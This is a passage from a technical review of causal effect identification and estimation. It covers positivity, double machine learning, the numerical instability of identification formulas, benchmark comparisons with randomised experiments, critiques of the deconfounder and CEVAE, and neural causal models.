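| Symptoms agree, neither drug | 5/9 | 5/9 |
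| Symptoms agree, both drugs | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Symptoms agree, second drug only | **4/9** | **5/9** |

The second drug causes the change in model 1, and the first drug causes it in model 2. (The paper prints 4/9 and 5/9 as the probabilities that both outcomes are 0, but in its models they are the probabilities that the outcomes are equal.) If nobody takes one drug without the other, no data can show which is responsible, and the formula for the effect of the second drug alone conditions on a group of patients that does not exist.

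*On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* explains that the do-calculus does not detect the problem because its derivations often cancel a common factor. They go from P₁ × Q = P₂ × Q to P₁ = P₂, which is valid only if Q is above zero.

Requiring every combination of values to occur would prevent this, but most formulas need less. Hwang, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference*, derive sufficient conditions for P(y | do(x)) in three familiar cases:

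| Formula | What has to occur in the population |
|---|---|
| Back-door, adjusting for Z | x together with every value of Z that occurs |
| Front-door, through M | x, and every value of M that can follow x together with every value of X that occurs |
| Napkin graph, W → Z → X → Y | some value of Z that occurs with every value of W, and at least once with x |

In the job-training example, W is the test result and Z is a free place. If the city gave places to everyone who passed and to nobody who failed, neither value of Z would occur with both test results, and the formula would be undefined. If the city also gave places to some who failed, the analyst could use Z = 1 but not Z = 0.

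The condition can hold for one action and fail for another. Suppose every smoker in the running example had tar. The front-door formula would still give the cancer rate if everyone smoked (0.65), because there would be both smokers and non-smokers with tar. The rate if nobody smoked would be 0.155 + 0.45q, where q is the cancer rate smokers would have without tar. With no tar-free smokers to estimate it from, q could be anything from 0 to 1, so the effect of smoking could be anywhere from 0.045 to 0.495.

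Two formulas for the same effect can require different positivity conditions. Hwang and colleagues give cases in which the data allow adjustment for one variable but not for another, or front-door but not back-door adjustment. Their version of the identification algorithm returns a positivity condition with each formula. These conditions are sufficient, but the effect may still be identifiable when one of them fails. Chen and Darwiche prove that if a treatment has a directed path to an outcome that doesn't pass through another treatment, every value of that treatment must occur for the effect to be identifiable. Nobody has a complete list of necessary conditions for an arbitrary graph.

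A combination that occurs in the population may still be missing from the sample. Zivich and colleagues distinguish deterministic positivity, which concerns the population, from stochastic positivity, which concerns the sample. Smokers with no tar and no cancer make up 2.5 per cent of the population in the running example, so a sample of 100 people has an 8 per cent chance of containing none. A flexible regression will still make a prediction for them by extrapolating from other people, often without warning. A common precaution is to drop cases whose estimated probability of treatment is close to 0 or 1. Young and Dillon (2026) recommend this in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, but point out that the estimate then describes only the remaining cases.

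### How double machine learning works

An analyst can estimate the back-door formula by counting when there is one binary confounder. With hundreds of recorded confounders, hardly any two people have the same values, so the analyst has to predict the outcome with a regression. Random forests and neural networks can fit complicated relationships, but the penalties that keep them stable pull their predictions towards the average (regularisation bias), and weak penalties let them fit noise in the sample.

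Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues published a remedy in 2018 called double/debiased machine learning (DML). Jung, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Estimating Identifiable Causal Effects on Markov Equivalence Class through Double Machine Learning*, reduce it to two ideas, an orthogonal score and cross-fitting.

For back-door adjustment, DML needs two auxiliary predictions, called nuisance functions. One is g(z), the probability of the outcome among treated people with confounders z. The other is the propensity score e(z), the probability of treatment given z. For a person with treatment x (0 or 1), outcome y and confounders z, the score is

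g(z) + [x / e(z)] × [y − g(z)]

and its average over everyone estimates P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). Averaging the first term alone would give the ordinary plug-in estimate. The second term corrects it with the prediction errors among treated people, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to be treated.

If the analyst uses imperfect estimates ĝ and ê, the average is wrong by the mean of

(1 − e/ê) × (ĝ − g)

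This is a product of two errors, so it is zero if either function is correct. This property is called double robustness. If both functions are slightly wrong, the product is much smaller than either error. A score is orthogonal when small errors in the nuisance functions have no first-order effect on its average.

The running example shows the difference if somebody records the genotype. Among smokers, the cancer rate is 0.87 for carriers and 0.37 for others, and the propensity scores are 0.8 and 0.2. The correct estimate of the cancer rate if everyone smoked is 0.62. A penalty might shrink the two cancer rates towards the smokers' average of 0.77 and the two propensity scores towards 0.5.

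| Shrinkage | Plug-in estimate | Error | Orthogonal score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.650 | 0.030 | 0.630 | 0.010 |
| 10 per cent | 0.635 | 0.015 | 0.623 | 0.003 |
| 5 per cent | 0.628 | 0.008 | 0.621 | 0.001 |

Halving the shrinkage halves the plug-in error but cuts the other error to little more than a quarter of its size, so the regressions don't have to converge quickly. If their errors shrink in proportion to N^(−1/4), where N is the number of records, the product of those errors shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/2), which is as fast as ordinary sampling error. With 10,000 records, N^(−1/4) is 0.1 and N^(−1/2) is 0.01.

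The correction fails if the model has memorised the records. Its prediction for each person then equals that person's outcome, which leaves no prediction errors to correct with. Cross-fitting prevents this:

1. Divide the records at random into several parts.
2. Set one part aside and fit both nuisance functions on the others.
3. Compute the scores for the part set aside.
4. Repeat for every part and average the results.

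### What "debiased" refers to

DML removes bias from regularisation and overfitting, but not from hidden confounding. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) state that DML relies on unconfoundedness, the assumption that no hidden confounder of treatment and outcome remains after adjusting for the recorded variables. They add that nobody can test this assumption.

Without data on the genotype or tar, DML can make the estimate worse. It would move the estimated effect of smoking from 0.40 to 0.54, further from the true 0.24, as the lighter penalty did in the earlier discussion of bias.

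DML can be part of an analysis that accounts for hidden confounders. For example, *Double Machine Learning for Conditional Moment Restrictions* (2025) applies it to instrumental variables and proxies. There, the instrument or the proxies address the confounding, under the assumptions described earlier, and DML only makes the estimation more accurate.

### From adjustment to every identifiable effect

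The ID algorithm's formulas can contain products and ratios of many conditional probabilities. According to Jung and colleagues, the only general way to estimate such formulas was previously to fit a separate model for each probability and plug in the results, which requires every model to be correct. Jung, Tian and Bareinboim extended double machine learning (DML) to all effects identifiable from a known graph. Their 2021 paper then covered effects identifiable from a partial ancestral graph, which causal discovery produces to summarize a class of graphs.

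The extension uses influence functions, which describe how the value of a formula responds when a little probability shifts towards a particular kind of record. They supply orthogonal scores, and the influence function of a long formula follows from those of its parts by rules that resemble the product rule of calculus. Suppose a formula multiplies two quantities, μ₁ and μ₂, and that V₁ and V₂ are scores whose averages are μ₁ and μ₂. The score for the product is

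V₁ μ₂ + (V₂ − μ₂) μ₁

In the front-door formula, one such product is the probability of tar among smokers, 0.9, times the cancer rate when everyone has tar, 0.65, or 0.585. If the fitted models give 0.8 and 0.60 instead, multiplying these estimates yields 0.48. The combined score averages 0.9 × 0.60 + (0.65 − 0.60) × 0.8 = 0.58. Its error is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, again the product of the two models' errors.

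*Semiparametric Inference For Causal Effects In Graphical Models With Hidden Variables* (Bhattacharya, 2020) attributes the limited use of identification algorithms to the difficulty of estimating the formulas they produce from data. The paper derives doubly robust estimators for a large class of graphs with one treatment and one outcome, including those that allow back-door or front-door adjustment. For every other identifiable effect, it gives a method that weights the records.

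### Identifiable effects that magnify errors

Orthogonal scores reduce the influence of poorly fitted models, but some effects are extremely sensitive to errors in P(v) itself. Schulman and Srivastava measured this sensitivity in *Stability of Causal Inference* (2016) with the condition number, the largest factor by which a formula can magnify a very small relative error in its input. If the condition number is 1,000, probabilities accurate to one part in a million may yield an effect accurate only to one part in a thousand.

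They constructed graphs with n recorded variables in which the effect is identifiable but the condition number grows almost as fast as exp(√n). A calculation then loses roughly √n binary digits of precision. A better algorithm cannot avoid this loss, because the condition number depends on the relation between P(v) and the effect, not on the method used to compute it. More data help only slowly, because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of records. Offsetting a condition number of 1,000 therefore takes a million times as many records.

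The graphs consist of layers, which the ID algorithm removes one at a time. For each layer it multiplies many conditional probabilities and then sums out a variable. The multiplication enlarges any error, and Schulman and Srivastava chose the probabilities so that the sum does not average the error away. The intervention is also unusually large, setting 23 variables at once in their drawing of a 29-variable case.

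Such extreme cases cannot arise for a single treatment if no chain of bidirected edges joins it to any of its children. This is Tian and Pearl's test for whether the treatment's effect on all other variables can be identified. When a graph passes the test, the condition number grows at most in proportion to the number of variables. The smoking example with tar passes, but the Napkin graph fails and so lacks this guarantee, although errors have little room to build up in a graph with four variables.

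Instability also makes small mistakes in the graph more serious. Suppose an effect is identifiable only if the analyst ignores a weak edge, one that can change the probabilities of the variable it points to by at most 1 per cent. Schulman and Srivastava prove that some model without the edge has nearly the same observational distribution and effect, both within about 1 per cent. But the analyst's data come from the real model, which includes the edge. If the condition number is large, the 1 per cent difference between the two observational distributions can make the estimate badly wrong.

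### Comparing adjusted estimates with experiments

Researchers test whether adjustment removes confounding in practice by comparing its results with those of a randomised experiment. Robert LaLonde did this for a job-training programme in 1986, and Young and Dillon describe the results of later comparisons as mixed.

Gordon and colleagues made a much larger comparison using 663 advertising experiments on Facebook, with a median of 7.4 million users per experiment. In each one, Facebook randomly divided eligible users into a test group, who could see the advertisement, and a control group, who could not. A typical campaign reached 77 per cent of its test group. The rest did not see the advertisement because, for instance, they were not online at the right times or other advertisers won the auctions for space on their screens.

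The difference between the test and control groups gave the true effect on the users who saw the advertisement. The researchers then ignored the control group and compared exposed with unexposed members of the test group, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to do. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features, including age, interests, recent online activity, earlier purchases from the advertiser and Facebook's prediction of how each user would respond. They used neural networks to estimate both nuisance functions for DML. They also tried propensity score matching, an older method that compares users with similar probabilities of exposure.

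They measured 1,673 outcomes and expressed each effect as lift, the percentage by which the advertisement raised the rate of an action among those who saw it.

| Type of outcome | Experiment, median lift | DML, median lift | Matching, median lift | DML, median absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 points |
| Middle, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 points |
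| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 points |

An advertiser who needs a 20 per cent lift to cover costs would continue a campaign based on the median DML estimate for late outcomes, but would stop it based on the median experimental result. DML improved on a simple comparison of exposed and unexposed users in roughly four fifths of cases. But when the experiment found a statistically significant effect, the DML estimate differed significantly from the experimental estimate 75 per cent of the time.

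Both estimates describe the same campaign and the same kind of user, so differences between populations cannot explain the gap. A shortage of comparable users may explain part of it, since errors were larger in campaigns that left fewer people unexposed. Gordon and colleagues think the main problem is the data rather than the models. Facebook runs billions of auctions a day to decide who sees an advertisement, and it does not keep their details for later analysis. If they are right, a bidirected edge between exposure and purchase remains after adjustment for all 5,000 features, and the effect is not identifiable from these records.

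The results of Young and Dillon's comparison were more varied. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random 2.6 per cent of the devices in an experiment. In a separate sample of similar devices, 4.5 per cent of users had already turned it on themselves, and these users tended to use their computers more. The researchers had the same hardware and usage records for both samples and studied two measures of performance.

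For a general measure, careful adjustment reproduced the experimental result. But DML-type estimates could be as biased as a simple comparison of averages when the researchers did not tune the machine-learning models to the data. For the measure that the feature was meant to change, no method came close to the 43 per cent fall found in the experiment; the best estimates put it at 54 per cent.

Both analyses used the same treatment, devices and recorded variables. But a hidden confounder has to influence the outcome as well as the treatment, so the decision to turn on a feature can be confounded with one outcome and not with another. Without the experiment, an analyst could easily have trusted the wrong result. The estimate of 54 per cent passed a common form of sensitivity analysis, because no plausible confounder was strong enough to reduce it to zero. Young and Dillon therefore suggest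 also testing other thresholds, such as the smallest effect that would justify the cost of the treatment. The recorded variables explained almost none of the variation in this outcome, which they regard as another warning sign. The success with the general measure does not prove that it had no hidden confounders, since two biases in opposite directions can cancel.

Estimates of how a treatment affects particular kinds of people can be even less reliable than estimates of its average effect. Yu and Sun (2024), in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, ran 16 methods for estimating these group-specific effects on 43,200 samples drawn from 12 datasets. In 62 per cent of cases, the estimates had a larger mean squared error than an estimate of zero effect for everyone.

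An adjusted estimate can differ from an experimental result for reasons other than hidden confounding. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (Demirel, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme that included both an observational study and a trial of hormone therapy after the menopause. The observational study suggested that the therapy protected women against heart disease and stroke, but the trial found that it raised their risk. Demirel and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to selection bias at enrolment. Many women in the observational study had started the therapy before they joined, and those who suffered an early heart attack or stroke were less likely to enter the treated group. Recording more confounders would not have removed this bias.

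One proposed method tells the causes of the gap apart by looking at which patients show the largest gap. If a hidden confounder is responsible, the gap should be widest among patients whose treatment and outcome are hard to predict from the records, because the unrecorded factor has the most influence on them. If an unrecorded factor affects who enters the study, the gap should instead be widest among patients whose participation and outcome are hard to predict. The method requires a trial that covers the same kinds of patients, and its theory assumes the unrecorded factor is unrelated to the recorded ones.

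## Testing methods that infer the hidden confounder from the data

Adjusting for more than 5,000 recorded features still left large errors in Facebook's advertising estimates. Some machine-learning methods go further and try to infer the hidden confounder itself from patterns in the recorded variables, and then adjust for what they have inferred. The identifiability theorems apply to these methods too, so an analyst can ask three questions about any of them:

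1. Which causal graph does the method assume, including bidirected edges?
2. Does that graph contain a hedge for the effect?
3. If so, which further assumption or additional data rules out every answer but one?

If the graph has no hedge, the method estimates a known formula. If the graph has a hedge and nothing breaks it, the method still returns a number, but the data and the graph don't determine it.

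### How the deconfounder works

Wang and Blei (2019), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, proposed the deconfounder for problems with many treatments. Their example is a film producer who wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre is a confounder, because action films hire certain actors and also tend to earn more. If the dataset lists casts and revenues but not genres, the producer proceeds as follows:

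1. Fit a factor model to the casts alone. Such a model gives each film a hidden variable and assumes that, once this variable is fixed, the actors' appearances are independent of one another.
2. Check the model by hiding part of each cast and comparing the model's predictions with the truth. The ideal score is about 0.5, and Wang and Blei accept anything above 0.1.
3. Estimate each film's hidden variable from its cast. The estimate is called the substitute confounder.
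4. Adjust for the substitute as if it were a recorded variable.

A hidden variable that influences the casting of several actors makes their appearances depend on one another. Wang and Blei therefore argue that if the appearances are independent given the substitute, no such confounder remains. A variable that influences the casting of only one actor doesn't create this dependence, so the method assumes that the analyst has recorded every confounder that affects only one treatment. Wang and Blei call this assumption "no unobserved single-cause confounders" and consider it weaker than the usual assumption of no hidden confounders at all, and more plausible when there are many treatments. In a genetic study with 100,000 variants per person, for example, a confounder is unlikely to affect just one. The method also requires positivity and assumes that one film's cast does not affect another film's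 revenue.

The graph has an arrow from every treatment to the outcome Y, and a hidden variable U that influences the treatments and Y. Its projection therefore contains both A → Y and A ↔ Y for each treatment A. These two edges form the bow arc graph, so there is a hedge however many treatments there are. Any solution has to come from the factor model, which places restrictions on U that a graph cannot express, such as allowing it only two values.

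### What a perfect factor model leaves open

*On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (D'Amour, 2019) showed that such a restriction is not enough, even if it reveals exactly how U is related to the treatments. The example below uses D'Amour's argument with invented numbers.

A studio makes equal numbers of action films and romances. Each of its three actors appears in 80 per cent of the action films and 20 per cent of the romances, independently of the others within each genre. A factor model with two genres can recover all these figures from the casts. It cannot determine which genre is which, but this does not matter because the back-door formula averages over the confounder, as *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025) points out.

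Take the films that feature the first two actors but not the third. Of these, 80 per cent are action films, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 is four times 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. Suppose 60 per cent of them are hits. To predict the hit rate if every film had this cast, the producer has to give the two genres equal weight, which requires a separate hit rate for each. The records contain only the total. For every 100 films with this cast, the 60 hits could be divided in many ways:

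| Hits among 80 action films | Hits among 20 romances | Hit rate if every film had this cast |
|---|---|---|
| 48 (0.60) | 12 (0.60) | **0.60** |
| 40 (0.50) | 20 (1.00) | **0.75** |
| 60 (0.75) | 0 (0.00) | **0.375** |

All three rows are consistent with the factor model and the records. D'Amour proves more generally that if the outcome model is unrestricted, either P(y | do(a)) equals P(y | a), so there is no bias to correct, or the effect of the treatments is not identifiable.

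Adding actors makes it easier to infer a film's genre but creates a problem with positivity. With 20 such actors, a typical action film has 16 of them, and a film with exactly that cast is about 17 million times as likely to be an action film as a romance, so in practice nobody will see how this cast does in a romance. If 60 per cent of the films with this cast are hits, the hit rate if every film had this cast is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × q, where q is the unknown rate for romances. Since q could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.80, a wider range than with three actors.

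Assuming linear equations does not necessarily help. In D'Amour's linear example with normally distributed variables, the data do not determine the scale of U. They are compatible with effects of the opposite sign and with effects almost twice as large as the true ones, and this range of effects need not shrink as the number of treatments grows.

Software will still return a single estimate. D'Amour fitted a binary model to 15,000 simulated records and added a weak penalty of the kind analysts use to stabilise a fit. By changing the penalty's target, he could move the estimate to any point in the range. When he added two proxies for U to the data, the penalty had almost no influence on the estimate.

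### Why independent treatments are not enough

D'Amour's argument applies even if the factor model has found the true confounder. In *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019) object that the model may not have found it. Conditioning on a variable can make the treatments independent of one another without making them independent of how the outcome would respond to them. Their *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020) uses parity to show this.

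Suppose half of all film scripts are good. If a script is good, the studio casts exactly one of two actors, and if it is bad, the studio casts both or neither. A coin toss decides between the two options. Each actor then appears in half of the films, and knowing whether one appears doesn't help predict whether the other does. A factor model finds no dependence to explain, so a substitute that carries no information will pass the check. Now suppose 70 per cent of good scripts and 30 per cent of bad ones become hits, regardless of the cast. Films with exactly one of the actors then have a hit rate of 70 per cent and the others 30 per cent, although neither actor affects a film's success.

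Real studios do not cast by parity, and the example violates faithfulness, which Wang and Blei must assume to infer from independence that no shared cause is left. But Ogburn and colleagues also describe a more ordinary failure, in which one treatment influences another. Suppose a drug causes nausea and doctors prescribe a second drug to treat it. Patients tend to take both drugs because of the nausea, so the substitute may capture it. If the first drug also affects recovery partly through nausea, adjusting for the substitute removes part of the drug's effect. In a 2019 reply, also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei advise against using the method when treatments influence one another.

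Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, answered the counterexamples by refining their assumptions, following a suggestion by Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang. First, some variable must make the treatments independent, contain no superfluous information and, together with the recorded confounders, remove all confounding of the treatments taken jointly. Second, a single function of the treatments must give every variable that makes them independent without superfluous information. The substitute then equals the confounder. The film example fails the first condition, because the variable that makes the two actors independent is trivial and doesn't remove the confounding by the script.

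In an April 2020 update, Ogburn and colleagues agreed that these assumptions are enough to control confounding, but argued that the assumptions invalidate the original theorems. If the cast determines the substitute, a cast can never be observed with a different cast's value, so the adjustment formula conditions on events of probability zero. Wang and Blei accept that positivity fails for the full set of treatments and say that their theorems rely on further technical assumptions. For example, one theorem requires that the confounder does not change the treatments' effects. Imai and Jiang (2019), in their *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, warn that such restrictions may severely limit where the method applies.

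The critics are right to reject the original general claim. A factor model that fits well does not identify the joint effect of all the treatments, even when there are no single-cause confounders. Factor models can still correct for confounding in particular settings, and Ogburn and colleagues give the example of genetic studies in which shared ancestry leaves the same structure in every variant and in the outcome. D'Amour (2019), in *Comment: Reflections on the Deconfounder*, sees a more selective use for the method, testing whether the recorded variables already capture the shared confounding for a particular question and accepting that they may not.

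### Using some treatments as proxies for others

*A Proxy Variable View of Shared Confounding* (Wang and Blei, 2021) justifies the algorithm differently. It drops the assumption that the treatments determine the confounder, and it considers the effects of only some of the treatments. Suppose the treatments are foods, the outcome is body fat and the hidden confounder is a healthy lifestyle. The analyst can find the effect of burgers by using other foods as proxies for lifestyle, as in the proximal formula.

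That formula needs a proxy that does not affect the outcome. Wang and Blei require only that some function of the remaining treatments is independent of the outcome, given the confounder and the other treatments. If two foods have no effect on body fat, for example, the effect of each single food is identifiable, whether or not the analyst knows which two they are. The proxies must also vary enough with the confounder, a condition called completeness. Together, these assumptions make the effect identifiable despite the hedge. This result is consistent with D'Amour's theorem, which concerns the effect of setting all the treatments at once.

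When every treatment affects the outcome, such a function is harder to find than the paper suggests. In the paper's example, bread and butter give pleasure only when served together, and the proposed function is whether exactly one of them is served. But this function does carry information about the outcome, because serving exactly one guarantees no pleasure.

In *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding*, Miao, Hu and colleagues (2020) allow any model of the outcome but restrict how the treatments depend on the confounder. According to Wang and Blei, one version of their approach assumes that at least half of the confounded treatments have no effect on the outcome.

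### Variational autoencoders for causal effects

The second family of methods uses recorded proxies for the hidden confounder. *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (Louizos, Shalit and colleagues, 2017) introduced the causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE). In the paper's example, socio-economic status affects both which medication patients receive and how healthy they are. That status is unrecorded, but income and place of residence are recorded and serve as proxies for it.

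CEVAE consists of several neural networks. An encoder takes a patient's proxies, treatment and outcome and returns a probability distribution for the hidden variable U. Decoders predict the proxies and the treatment from U, and the outcome from U and the treatment. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the records and penalises the encoder's distribution for departing from a standard normal. The back-door formula then gives the effect, using the learned U as the confounder.

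Treatment and outcome share a hidden cause, so the graph contains the bow arc hedge, which recording proxies does not remove. Louizos and colleagues prove that CEVAE gives the correct effect if it recovers the joint distribution of the confounder, proxies, treatment and outcome. Because the hedge rules out identification from the graph alone, the result depends on this premise, and they acknowledge that little theory shows when it holds. CEVAE does not require the analyst to know the confounder's form. Earlier methods with guarantees assumed either a known number of categories or linear equations with normal variables, but an analyst may not know whether a confounder such as socio-economic status is a single scale, two scales or a set of classes.

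*A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation with Deep Latent Variable Models* (Rissanen and Marttinen, 2021) tested whether CEVAE approaches the correct answer as the data grow. The effect is provably identifiable for the first three datasets below.

| Data | CEVAE's estimate with more and more records |
|---|---|
| Linear equations, normal variables, two proxies | Approaches the correct effect |
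| All variables binary, two proxies | Comes fairly close but does not converge to the correct effect |
| Linear equations, with a near copy of each proxy | Approaches the result of adjusting for the proxies directly |
| Infant health records, with one characteristic hidden | Also matches direct adjustment |

The binary case has the same structure as the earlier vaccination example. A simple formula based on the two proxies converged to the correct effect, but CEVAE did not, because it assumes a normally distributed confounder. A version of CEVAE with a binary hidden variable could find the correct effect, although training got stuck on some datasets. Choosing that version requires knowing that the confounder is binary, and CEVAE's main attraction was that the analyst would not need this kind of knowledge.

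In the third case, the near copies double the reward for reconstructing the proxies, so the model uses U to store the proxies instead of the confounder behind them. Halving the weight of this reward corrected the estimate, but reducing it further made the estimate wrong again. On the infant health records, no weight gave consistently correct results. An analyst who doesn't know the true effect has no obvious way to choose the weight.

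### Why good fit and benchmark scores cannot settle the matter

Rissanen and Marttinen also trained a linear version of CEVAE with one more hidden dimension than necessary. From some starting points, training produced a wrong estimate of the causal effect, but the training score was indistinguishable from that of a model with the correct effect.

D'Amour explains why fit is uninformative by writing any model of treatments a, outcome y and confounder u as a product:

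P(a, y, u) = P(a, y) × [P(u) c(u, a)] × c(y, u | a)

Each c measures the dependence between two variables as their joint probability divided by the product of their separate probabilities. The data determine the first factor, and the factor model describes the second. Neither determines the third, which is the dependence between outcome and confounder among cases with the same treatments. The effect depends on this third factor. The three rows of the film table differ only in this factor, so they predict new films equally well, and no number of held-out films can distinguish between them.

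The choice of graph raises the same difficulty, because two graphs can reproduce the records exactly and still imply different effects. In the vaccination example, adjusting for cancer screening and injuries gave an effect of −0.21, which would be correct if they were the confounders. The proximal formula gave −0.10, which is correct if they are only proxies.

Simulated benchmarks provide a true effect to compare estimates with, but their designers also choose the mechanism that generates the data. One benchmark in the CEVAE paper combines the records of 747 premature infants from the Infant Health and Development Program with outcomes simulated from their recorded characteristics, so there is no hidden confounder and ordinary adjustment is correct. Louizos and colleagues say that this benchmark does not require modelling proxies, and they built another from records of twin births, where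 the effect is identifiable. Rissanen and Marttinen found that CEVAE's estimates were inconsistent there too.

Changing the distribution of the hidden confounder in a simulation can reverse the ranking of two methods. Wang and Blei compared the deconfounder with a naive regression in a linear simulation with three treatments. When the confounder was normally distributed, the deconfounder's error stayed low even under strong confounding, while the regression's error grew quickly. When the confounder was uniformly distributed, which violates the completeness condition, the deconfounder was consistently worse than the regression.

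### What work from 2025 and 2026 claims

Recent papers state their methods' assumptions more explicitly. *Spatiotemporal Proximal Causal Inference under Hidden Confounding and Interference* (2026) states that methods based on the deconfounder generally lack nonparametric guarantees of identification. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) calls identifiability a central challenge for models such as CEVAE.

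Researchers are still extending the deconfounder. *Spatial Deconfounder* (2025) applies the idea to a single treatment in places that affect one another, such as neighbouring districts, by using the neighbours' treatments as the additional causes. Its proof assumes that the reconstructed variable captures the hidden confounding, which is what the original dispute was about. *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders* (2026) addresses the loss of positivity with a factor model that links each hidden factor to only some of the treatments.

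Other work restricts the confounder or the equations. *Causal Inference with Categorical Unobserved Confounder via Mixture Learning* (2026) proves identifiability for a confounder with a finite number of categories, given at least three proxies or treatments that are independent once the confounder is fixed. The proof also needs assumptions about the form of the treatment and outcome models. Such results can depend on details such as which curve turns a score into a probability. *Simultaneous Estimation of Multiple Treatment Effects from Observational Studies* (2025) cites a proof for linear, normally distributed treatments and a yes-or-no outcome, but the proof excludes the probit curve, a common choice. Analysts can rarely justify one curve over another from subject knowledge.

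*Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) combines an autoencoder with an instrumental variable and penalises any dependence between the instrument and the learned confounder. The instrument supplies information that CEVAE lacks, but the analyst has to justify it, as in any instrumental variable analysis.

*Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) also uses the name "deconfounder", but with a different graph. Its confounder is a feature of a recorded object, such as the tone of a text, and is a function of a generative model's internal representation of that object. Because the confounder is in the data and only has to be extracted, the bow arc hedge does not arise.

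*Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (Vollmer, Pfister and Weichwald, 2026) returns to the setting of CEVAE but replaces its open premise with the specific assumption that the analyst knows how the proxy depends on the confounder. A single proxy is then enough to identify the effect, provided that different distributions of the confounder always produce different distributions of the proxy. This condition fails, for example, if the proxy responds only to the square of a confounder that can be positive or negative. The paper's neural network, SPICE-Net, estimates the effect under these conditions.

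In the vaccination example, suppose the analyst has no data on screening but knows that the risk of injury is 0.1 for health-aware people and 0.3 for others. Vaccinated people have an injury rate of 0.15, so 75 per cent of them must be health-aware. Applying the same reasoning separately to people with and without a hospital admission gives the admission risks in each group and the true effect of −0.10. If the analyst wrongly believes the injury risk for others is 0.4, the calculation gives an effect of −0.18. Both values of the injury risk fit the records of vaccination, injury and admission exactly, so the correct value has to come from another source, such as a study that measured health awareness directly.

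## Testing neural causal models and pretrained networks

CEVAE and the deconfounder both assume a particular kind of hidden variable, and their answers can be wrong when the real confounder is of another kind. Two newer approaches try to avoid this assumption. Neural causal models use a neural network for every mechanism in a causal graph, so they can represent any confounder. Pretrained networks learn from millions of simulated causal models how to estimate an effect from a dataset. The same questions about the graph, the hedge and any further information apply to both approaches.

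### Neural causal models

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, define a neural causal model as a structural causal model whose functions are neural networks and whose hidden inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. For the smoking graph, X → M → Y with X ↔ Y, it has three networks:

- The network for X takes a random number U₁.
- The network for M takes X and another random number, U₂.
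- The network for Y takes M and, again, U₁.

U₁ can act as a hidden confounder because the networks for X and Y share it. To intervene on smoking, the analyst replaces the network for X with a constant and runs the other two.

Xia and colleagues prove that neural causal models can represent any structural causal model whose recorded variables have finitely many values, including all its interventional distributions. If the analyst has no record of tar, the networks can therefore reproduce models A, B and C from the first section equally well, although the effects in those models are 0.24, 0 and 0.54. Xia and colleagues show that, because of this flexibility, the causal hierarchy theorem also holds for neural causal models, so a perfect fit to the data almost never guarantees correct effects.

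The graph has to supply the missing restriction by limiting which inputs each network receives. An effect is identifiable among the neural models that respect a graph exactly when it is identifiable from the graph in the usual sense. So if the ID algorithm succeeds, every such model that fits P(v) perfectly gives the correct effect, even if its networks differ greatly from the real mechanisms. In the smoking example with tar recorded, it does not matter that the real confounder is a gene with two variants while the model's U₁ can be any number between 0 and 1.

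### An identifiability test that trains two networks

Neural causal models also offer a way to test identifiability without deriving a formula. The analyst trains two copies of the model on the same data. Both have to fit the data, but one also tries to make the effect as large as possible and the other as small as possible. With n records v₁, …, v_n, the copy that pushes the effect up minimises

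−(1/n) Σ_k log P(v_k) − λ log P(y | do(x))

where both probabilities come from the model. The other copy uses log(1 − P(y | do(x))) in the last term. The weight λ starts high and shrinks during training, so that in the end the fit to the data dominates. If the two effects then differ by less than a small threshold, the test reports that the effect is identifiable.

With perfect training and unlimited data, both copies would arrive at 0.24 in the smoking example with tar. Without tar, they would arrive at −0.23 and 0.77, the bounds from the earlier section on weaker answers.

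Xia and colleagues tried the test on eight small graphs. The effect was identifiable in four of them, including the front-door and Napkin graphs, but not in the other four, which included the bow arc and instrumental-variable graphs. The gap between the copies grew quickly and stayed large in the non-identifiable graphs, but shrank only slowly over 3,000 rounds of training in the identifiable ones. An analyst who stops training too early may therefore wrongly conclude that an effect is not identifiable.

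A more dangerous error occurs if the networks are too simple. Xia and colleagues give an example that works with the smoking data, again without tar. Suppose every model in the search has the form "Y equals X, unless a hidden bit H reverses it", where H may be related to X. To fit the data, H must be 1 for smokers without cancer and non-smokers with cancer, who make up 0.115 + 0.115 = 0.23 of the population. If everyone smoked, 77 per cent would then get cancer, and if nobody did, 23 per cent would. Every such model that fits the data therefore gives an effect of 0.54. The two copies would agree and the test would classify the effect as identifiable, although model B fits the same data with an effect of zero.

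When the graph is known, the ID algorithm determines with certainty whether an effect is identifiable, and it needs no training. Xia and colleagues therefore describe a hybrid in which a symbolic algorithm checks identifiability and a neural causal model then estimates the effect. The neural approach may be more useful for estimation than for deciding identifiability, since its estimates were competitive with those of a specialised method in their simulations. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2023) extends the approach to counterfactual questions.

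### Networks trained on simulated causal models

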